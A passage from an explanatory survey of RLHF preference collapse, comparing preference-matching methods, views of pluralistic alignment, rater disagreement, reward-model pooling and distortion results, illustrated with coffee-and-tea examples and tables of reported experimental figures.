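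*Conditional* preference matching fixes this by using the reference model to identify sensible text. Responses with a reference probability above some cut-off get the entropy term, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1. Under the best policy, responses above the cut-off occur in proportions that match the preferences, and gibberish stays rare because its reference probability is tiny.

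A cut-off can't separate meaningless answers from meaningful ones that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%. With a cut-off of 0.3, only coffee is exempt from the KL penalty, so the odds are 1.5 to 0.1 and coffee gets 94%, close to the 93% it gets under standard RLHF at $\beta = 1$. With a cut-off of 0.1, both drinks are exempt and the policy returns to 60/40.

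The experiments used cut-offs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Almost no complete response of ordinary length has a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the cut-off to each token. In that case the theorem, which concerns complete responses, guarantees the right proportions only among responses in which every token is likely.

### What the matching experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues tuned both models on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. To score a tuned model, they generated two responses to each test prompt and calculated how the model divided its probability between them. They then measured the KL divergence of this split from the one implied by the reward model. The average over prompts is the *preference matching divergence*, which is zero for a perfect match.

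The table compares standard RLHF with conditional matching at its best cut-off in each setting, using the May 2024 figures. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania.

| Model | $\beta$ | Matching divergence | Average length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 4.82 → 5.64 |
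| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 5.48 → 6.17 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 6.64 → 6.78 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 6.81 → 7.08 |

The paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41% come from the first and last rows, which use different values of $\beta$. For Llama at $\beta = 0.1$, within the range typical in practice, the improvement is 13%. The conditional method also roughly doubled the length of the answers and raised perplexity in every row. Although the method is built on an entropy bonus, it lowered the measured entropy, from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama at $\beta = 1$. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the model on responses above the cut-off.

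When $\beta$ is not 1, the experiments divide the reward by $\beta$ before matching. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target for a 60/40 preference is therefore 98/2 if the reward model is well calibrated. OPT's 0.68 is the best figure in the table, but it measures closeness to a sharpened target.

A more basic problem is that the metric compares the probabilities of two complete texts. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so two answers of different lengths can easily differ in probability by a factor of a million. Suppose a model answers "Coffee" half the time and otherwise recommends tea in one of a thousand equally likely phrasings. Comparing "Coffee" with any one of the tea answers gives coffee 99.9%, even though the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

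This also weakens the paper's evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice. For most pairs of responses, the reference model put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length are responsible. The conditional method's gains may also be related to length. Its answers average up to 257 tokens, which suggests they were running into a length limit, and answers of equal length avoid one cause of extreme probability ratios.

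A policy that perfectly matched preferences between texts would still not match preferences between opinions. If there are one coffee answer and ten tea answers, each with tea's usual reward, the matching policy suggests coffee only 13% of the time, because each of the ten tea phrasings gets its own share of the probability. To get coffee 60% of the time and tea 40%, someone would have to group the answers by what they recommend.

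### Soft Preference Learning

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the two halves of the KL penalty separate weights. Its method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the cross-entropy, is large when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The best policy is

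$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives standard RLHF. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the reference model and leaves $e^{r}$, which is plain preference matching. Settings in between can remove the sharpening while keeping some protection against gibberish. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy suggests coffee 65% of the time if the reference model suggests it 90% of the time, and 55% of the time if the reference model suggests it 10% of the time.

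The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like temperature, the setting that users raise to get more varied answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probability distribution for each token separately, so unlikely tokens can accumulate into nonsense. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole answers and keeps the answers in the same order of probability.

The experiments used a DPO-style version of the method on models from the Mistral-7B family. In the first experiment, the researchers generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine combinations, and on six of them it beat every sampling method they tried. Quality still fell as $\alpha$ rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsensical.

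Variety also helped with hard mathematics when the model had many attempts. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, the method solved 10% more than standard DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On multiple-choice questions, tuning with DPO made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and raising $\alpha/\beta$ reversed this with little or no loss of accuracy. These tests measure variety, problem-solving and calibration, but they don't show that answers occur in the proportions people prefer.

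The researchers got the best results with settings between standard training ($\alpha = \beta$) and proportional matching ($\alpha = 1$). One reason they suggest is that some disagreement in the training data is labelling error, and a policy that leans towards the majority filters out part of it.

Some other remedies for lost variety aim for a different distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy's probabilities become proportional to the rewards. This makes sense when rewards have a natural zero, as a score for a correct solution does, but Bradley–Terry rewards don't have one. With rewards of 0.41 for coffee and 0 for tea, the policy would suggest coffee every time. With the equivalent rewards of 100.41 and 100, it would suggest the two almost equally often.

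## Whether a model should mirror the split in human opinion

Preference matching assumes that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it, which is only one way to represent people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. Under *Overton pluralism*, a single answer covers all the reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model adopts a particular perspective on request. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model expresses each view in proportion to how common it is in a chosen population.

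If 60% of people prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, a distributional model recommends tea to a random 40% of users, regardless of their own preferences. An Overton model presents both as good choices to every user. A steerable model recommends tea to anyone who has mentioned preferring it. Preference matching serves only the distributional aim.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and drawing the line too generously creates false balance. Steering a model towards a group's perspective can produce a stereotype of the group. A distributional model needs a target population, and it repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Sorensen and colleagues consider distributional pluralism crucial for simulating a population, for example when piloting a survey, but undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

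### The case for matching

The main argument for mirroring the split is that a model could influence people's opinions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If a widely used model gives the most popular answer 99% of the time, it may reinforce the dominant view at the expense of the others.

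With matching, all four views would still appear across users' conversations, but a user who asked once would see only one. An Overton answer would show each user all four, so they could compare them.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the right choice depends on whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. The example supports matching less than it seems to. A manager who asks a matching model once gets one dish, drawn at random according to the split, and would have to ask many times to learn the split itself. Asking what share of customers prefer each dish would be simpler. That question has a correct answer, and Xiao and colleagues don't propose matching for such questions.

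Random answers also suit individual users poorly. If 60% of users prefer coffee and 40% prefer tea, always suggesting coffee pleases 60% of them. A model that matches the split by suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time pleases 52% on average, because coffee drinkers get their preferred answer 60% of the time and tea drinkers get theirs 40% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$). Mentioning both drinks, or asking what the user likes, could please nearly everyone.

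Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, argue for proportionality partly because it is more stable. Without a KL penalty, a shift in support from just under half to just over half flips the model's answer completely, so a small sampling error, or a small group that misreports its preferences, can decide the answer everyone gets. Under exact proportionality, a group's favourite never gets more than the group's share of the population, however the group votes. The KL penalty already softens the flip, as in the 51/49 example in the previous section.

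### What tuning does to a model's opinions

The argument from influence matters only if tuned models really do hide views. Sorensen and colleagues compared models with people on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international surveys. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and the public's, which is zero for a perfect match. For respondents in the United States, the distances were:

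| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26, so even the untuned models were further from Americans than Japanese people were. Tuning also made the models' answers less spread out. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier compared models with American opinion polls, in 2023, and also found that tuned models resembled the public less. The one exception in the newer tests was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, but Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about this result because the two versions available from OpenAI may not be the same model before and after tuning.

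All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the figures may not hold for current assistants. The comparisons also cover tuning as a whole, including imitation of example answers, so they can't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

Multiple-choice tests also don't let a model answer "it depends". Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, let models answer freely. They put 434 short, controversial questions to Llama 2 7B before and after tuning, took five answers to each, and had GPT-4 classify the answers as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The untuned model mostly took one side. The tuned model mostly presented both, and its five answers to a question agreed more with one another. It was therefore less pluralistic than the untuned model by the distributional standard but more pluralistic by the Overton standard.

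Lake and colleagues conclude that quality control and merging several answers into one largely explain the apparent loss of variety. Untuned answers containing something that the tuned model left out were usually unhelpful. But GPT-4 judged the helpfulness, and as a tuned model it might mark down the same views that other tuned models omit. Five samples also give only a 41% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

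Still, their result weakens the argument from influence, because a model that looks collapsed on a survey may present more views to its users than its untuned version did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF specifically to teach one small model to cover several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their answers. Ordinary RLHF may not reliably widen the range of views because, as Sorensen and colleagues note, people tend to prefer assertive answers.

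### Disagreement as labelling error

A matching policy reproduces the split in the labels, whatever caused it. If everyone would prefer the same answer on reflection, but 15% of labels are mistakes, the policy gives the worse answer 15% of the time. If 10% of people truly prefer the second answer, the same error rate raises their apparent share to 22%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* cites a 37% disagreement rate between raters and acknowledges that much of the disagreement in its training data may come from such mistakes.

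That figure has been misreported in the literature. Xiao and colleagues attribute 37% to OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as disagreement among labellers, and 23% to Anthropic, as disagreement between labellers and researchers, but the original papers have the numbers the other way round. Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. The 37% therefore does come from the data used in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, but it measures disagreement between researchers and raters, not among the raters. The 23% comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, and those who had produced it agreed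 72.6% of the time.

None of these rates measures how much of the disagreement is error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority verdict of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Either errors averaging out or differences in taste could produce that rise. Suppose that 83% of people really prefer one summary in each pair, and that researchers are no different from anyone else. Two people would then agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a researcher 78% of the time.

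*Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some disagreement therefore comes from asking people to combine two criteria. That disagreement may come partly from real differences in how much people value safety and partly from the ambiguity of the question, and nobody would want a model to match the part caused by ambiguity.

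Labellers can also share a mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A policy that mirrors the split in their preferences would include such links often, and one that favours the majority would include them even more often.

### What a single reward model represents

A matching policy represents the people who supplied the comparisons, and there may be very few of them. Anthropic found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of its data. Xiao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's comparisons, as did *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT.

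The reward model then pools these people into one set of scores. With two responses, the pooled scores preserve the split. With three or more, they may not. Suppose that people rank three drinks as follows:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | coffee | water | tea |
| 40% | tea | water | coffee |
| 15% | water | coffee | tea |

Water gets the highest reward because it beats coffee by 55% to 45% and tea by 60% to 40%, although only 15% of people like it best. Coffee is the first choice of 45% and tea of 40%. If labellers compare each pair equally often and a Bradley–Terry reward model is fitted to their choices, a policy that perfectly matches the reward model's probabilities will suggest water 40% of the time, coffee 35% and tea 25%.

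This is an instance of a general result. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing in 2023 that Bradley–Terry rewards rank responses in the same order as the *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by the share of its comparisons it wins, so a widely acceptable compromise can win even if it is nobody's first choice.

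A better reward model would not solve the problem, because pairwise comparisons don't determine how many people like each option best. For example, in one population, half the people rank coffee first, tea second and water third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every comparison splits 50/50 in both populations, but tea is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of people in the second. Kim and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method based only on pairwise comparisons can always match first choices exactly. Their method works out which population shares are compatible with the comparisons and guarantees each group's favourite at least some fraction of that group's share.

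Pooling comparisons also loses information about how strongly each person feels. Someone who slightly prefers coffee counts as much as someone who can't drink it. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers how strongly they preferred an answer, but used the ratings only to discard the weakest preferences.

Some methods keep groups separate instead. MaxMin-RLHF trains a reward model for each group and tunes the policy to maximise the worst-off group's reward minus the KL penalty. The resulting policy need not represent groups in proportion to their size. If coffee drinkers and tea drinkers each get a reward of 1 for their own drink and 0 for the other, and the penalty is negligible, the best policy suggests each drink half the time, even if tea drinkers are 1% of the population. The method also requires comparing rewards between groups, but preference data from within a group determines its rewards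 only up to an added constant.

In practice, MaxMin-RLHF works less well for small groups because they supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, with a simulated majority that liked positive reviews and a simulated minority that liked concise ones. The minority's scores came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the population. Their alternative learns features of preference from everyone's data and separately estimates only how each group weights those features. It beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate, with the clearest gains where the minority was small.

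Personalised reward models learn a representation of each user, which suits steerable pluralism. However, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that when data on each user are sparse, one such method can ignore the user representation and revert to a single reward for everyone.

### Many wordings of one opinion

Even a perfect reward model does not solve the wording problem described in the previous section, where ten ways of suggesting tea together take probability away from the one way of suggesting coffee. Voting theorists call a similar problem *cloning*, in which adding near-copies of a candidate changes the result of an election.

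*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-copies of responses also distort the reward model. A response's reward depends on how often it beats the other responses on average, so adding copies of one it beats easily raises its reward. In the experiment, a language model judged descriptions of Paris while playing three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions featuring romance got the highest average reward at first, but descriptions featuring art got the highest after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset.

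Procaccia and colleagues' remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so near-copies divide one weight between them. With this change, the rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same when the copies were added. Procaccia and colleagues don't know how common such copies are in real datasets.

The remedy corrects the rewards but not the policy's probabilities, so a developer who wanted to match opinions would still have to group the answers by what they recommend. The result would depend on the grouping. For example, green tea could count as tea or as a third drink.

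### Proportions and average welfare

Gölz and colleagues ask whether RLHF makes users satisfied on average, rather than whether a model matches the proportions of human opinion. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 5 means that users might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

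In Gölz and colleagues' model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $k$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (They write $k$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Because $\sigma$ flattens out, a very strong preference affects choices only slightly more than a fairly strong one.

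Suppose that $k = 10$ and 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from tea and nothing from any other drink. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other drinks and nothing from tea. Every comparison then splits 50/50, yet tea provides five times as much average utility as any other drink. If there are many drinks and each user makes only one comparison, no method can do better than guessing which drink has the highest average utility. Some distortion is therefore unavoidable, and for large $k$ the minimum is about $k/2$.

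*Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this minimum. It treats tuning as a game between two policies, where a policy wins if people prefer its response, and looks for a policy that no opponent can beat on average. RLHF has higher distortion, which is at least about $k$ for large $k$ without a KL constraint and can grow exponentially in $k$ with one.

The exponential case involves three responses. Labellers see the third in most comparisons, but the reference model almost never produces it. The reward model therefore ranks the first two mainly by how often labellers prefer each to the third, and can get their order wrong. A policy that has to stay near the reference model must choose between those two, and picks the worse one.

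*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes this to a mismatch between the distribution of responses that labellers compare and the distribution that the reference model generates. Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one it answers. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF with a limit on extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to $k$, which is optimal up to a constant factor. When they differ, in the regime the paper treats as representative, distortion grows in proportion to the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

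In the standard procedure, labellers compare responses from the same model that later serves as the reference, so the mismatch should be small. It can be larger in practice because comparisons are reused across models. Anthropic collected comparisons of responses from several kinds of model, including some already tuned with RLHF, and others, including Xiao and colleagues, use them to tune unrelated models.

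The reply defends RLHF against the charge of low average welfare, which is different from preference collapse. A model maximizes average utility by always giving the response with the highest average utility, so it never needs to vary its answers. That means always suggesting coffee if everyone cares equally about their drink, or always suggesting tea if tea drinkers care more than 1.5 times as much as coffee drinkers. A policy can serve users well on average while never giving the answer that 40% of them prefer.

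Nash learning doesn't give answers in proportion to human preferences either. When one response beats every other in pairwise votes, the method always gives that response, even if it wins with only 51%. In the three-drink example, it would always suggest water. It mixes answers only when no response beats all the others.

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different payoff could make such a game match preferences. They prove that no smooth payoff computed from pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. This result does not apply to preference matching, because that method's entropy term depends on the policy's own probabilities as well as on people's preferences. Three of the five authors, including Xiao, also worked on the original preference-collapse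 paper.
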